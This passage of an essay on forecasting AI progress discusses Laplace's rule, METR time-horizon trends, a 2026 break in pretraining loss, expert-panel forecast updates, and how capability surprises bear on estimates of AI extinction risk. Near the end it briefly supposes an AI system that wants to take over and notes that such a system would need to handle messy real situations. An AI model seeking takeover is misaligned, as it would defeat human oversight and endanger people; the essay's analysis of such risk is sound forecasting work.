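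Counting events works well when the chance of the event stays about the same from year to year, as with asteroid strikes, but badly when something is climbing steadily towards a threshold. Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person one minute, this length doubles every six months, and a forecaster wants to know when AI will manage a 16-hour task. Laplace's rule, the starting point for Davidson's forecast of AGI, counts each year without success as a failed attempt.

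| Years passed | Longest task AI can do | Chance of a 16-hour task within a year, by Laplace's rule | Within a year, if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 50% | No |
| 1 | 4 minutes | 33% | No |
| 2 | 16 minutes | 25% | No |
| 3 | 64 minutes | 20% | No |
| 4 | 4 hours 16 minutes | 17% | Yes |

The rule gives its lowest estimate just before the event happens, because each year of failure lowers the estimate even though the AI also gets four times closer to the threshold.

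In 2022 a forecaster could truthfully say that no AI had ever won gold at the Olympiad, and could still have said so a few days before one did. Anyone who based a forecast on those past failures would have put the chance of gold too low. The superforecasters also put it too low, at 2.3%, but the scores don't show whether they reasoned this way.

Predicting no change and extrapolating the past rate of change give roughly the same forecast when a trend is shallow, so "no change" is hard to beat for slow-moving quantities. If the trend is steep, only extrapolation has much chance of being right, and only if the trend continues.

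### Trends that change speed

AI forecasters watch METR's time horizon more closely than any other trend. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve that relates an AI system's success rate to that time. The system's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually spends several times less.

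METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, a later update showed that for recent models it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

People who follow this trend professionally have still missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without the large jump he had thought possible.

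Five months later, in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made the opposite error when she forecast the 50% horizon for the end of the year. The best measurement was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by year's end. She allowed for some recent acceleration and chose 24, with a one in five chance that the horizon would exceed 40. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) expected more than 100 hours by December, if the horizon could still be measured. METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few hard tasks left, the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

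METR's data are more reliable on how fast AI time horizons are growing than on how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Progress may also be uneven even if the doubling time is steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

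The sharpest recent break from trend is in a different measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. This is often expressed as perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had to choose between two equally likely options. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), released on 22 November, gives OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of the company's own code.

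In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Somebody who carefully extended the 2022 to 2025 trend would therefore have been badly wrong about 2026, as would somebody who assumed no change.

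The explanation may be fairly ordinary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and made two years of delayed gains at once. This fits the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If gw is right, the slow years were as unusual as the fast months, and neither trend is a good guide to 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how the scores were measured. Mowshowitz doubts that, but OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

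AI improved even in the years when loss was flat. Companies made most of those gains in later stages of training, especially by teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to these reasoning models. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke sharply from its trend, while two broad indices of capability, ECI and MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output.

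A forecaster who uses a base rate of change faces a version of the reference class problem, because they have to choose what to measure and over which years. Loss, for example, would have been a poor guide to the reasoning models, since it leaves out the later training that produced them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it doesn't depend on that later stage. When AI is improving quickly, using trends is still better than counting past failures, but a forecaster should give a wide range and expect the rate of improvement to change.

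### How the expert panel changed its mind

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to track how opinions change. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers to the same question in April and May 2026. Respondents rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

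| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, mostly because the superforecasters changed their answers. Their most common choice went from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. Four months of argument in the tournament had not changed forecasts much, so forecasters may respond more to news about AI than to specialists' arguments. But about three quarters of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

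The superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts on some questions. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while the median expert predicted 2030.

The panel also forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

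The table shows where different trends would have led by 31 December.

| Starting point | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours on 20 April | 3.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 3.1 hours on 8 May | 6.7 hours | 12 hours |

The experts' median matches what you get by extending the old seven-month trend from the April record, though they may not have worked it out that way. By then METR's data already pointed to faster doubling. Companies have released stronger models since May, so the experts' forecast was almost certainly too low. It is harder to say how far off it was, partly because METR warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on that work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

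The panel's forecasts for AGI extend much further ahead. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

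Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive have a poor record. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 such predictions, going back to the 1950s. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, whenever the prediction was made, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, but AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

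The panel's median of 2050 is 24 years after the survey, so it falls in the same range. The panel may not be repeating an old mistake, since human-level AI will be 20 years away at some point, if it ever arrives. The old predictions were too early, whereas the recent forecasts of test scores were too late, so someone who remembers only one of these records will correct in the wrong direction half the time. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later and then earlier within a year.

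### From capability to harm

The resolved questions tested only forecasts of what AI would be able to do, which the superforecasters got wrong. A forecast of catastrophe also depends on what will happen if AI becomes very capable, so those errors alone don't show that the superforecasters are probably also wrong to think AI is unlikely to kill everyone.

The median sceptic in the 2023 project already gave very capable AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and catastrophe only a 0.12% chance. If all of that 0.12% comes from futures with such AI, raising the 90% to certainty raises the risk only to 0.13%. Surprisingly fast progress matters more to sceptics who were relying on slow progress. Someone who was calm mainly because governments would have a century to prepare, and who now expects them to have twenty years, should raise their estimate of the risk a good deal. A sceptic who thinks it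 is extremely hard to kill every human being has less reason to change their estimate.

More capable AI could also do more good. The experts and superforecasters on the panel raised their estimates of AI's importance, but 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years.

High scores on tests may also exaggerate what AI can do in practice. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that lead its capability index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an estimate of the 80% horizon with figures from inside AI companies. The estimate, 26.7 hours in September 2026, was reconstructed from Epoch AI's index rather than measured by METR.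 It is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

This gap should reassure people somewhat about the near future, because an AI system that wanted to take over would have to cope with messy situations too. But the hope that AI will make itself safe depends on the same skills. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. If AI gets better at building AI before it gets better at this kind of judgement, progress could speed up without safety research keeping pace.

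The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between individuals' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. This weakens the case for trusting the experts more about harm because they did better on capability. However, the accuracy measure included questions about hydrogen and bioweapons as well as AI, so skill at forecasting AI in particular could still be linked to estimates of long-run risk.

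Even if skill at forecasting AI capabilities does carry over to forecasting harm, it can raise the estimated risk only slightly. A reader who in 2022 gave equal weight to the tournament's two median estimates of extinction from AI, 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters, would have put the risk at about 1.7%. On average, the experts gave the observed AI results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the reader treats those results as a single surprise and assumes that skill carries over fully, the experts' weight rises from 50% to 72% and the estimate to about 2.3%. If the results had been four independent surprises, the estimate would be just under 3%. However badly the superforecasters did, this method can't push the estimate above 3%, because it only averages the two groups' estimates. Reaching the concerned group's 20% takes an argument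 about what very capable AI systems would do.
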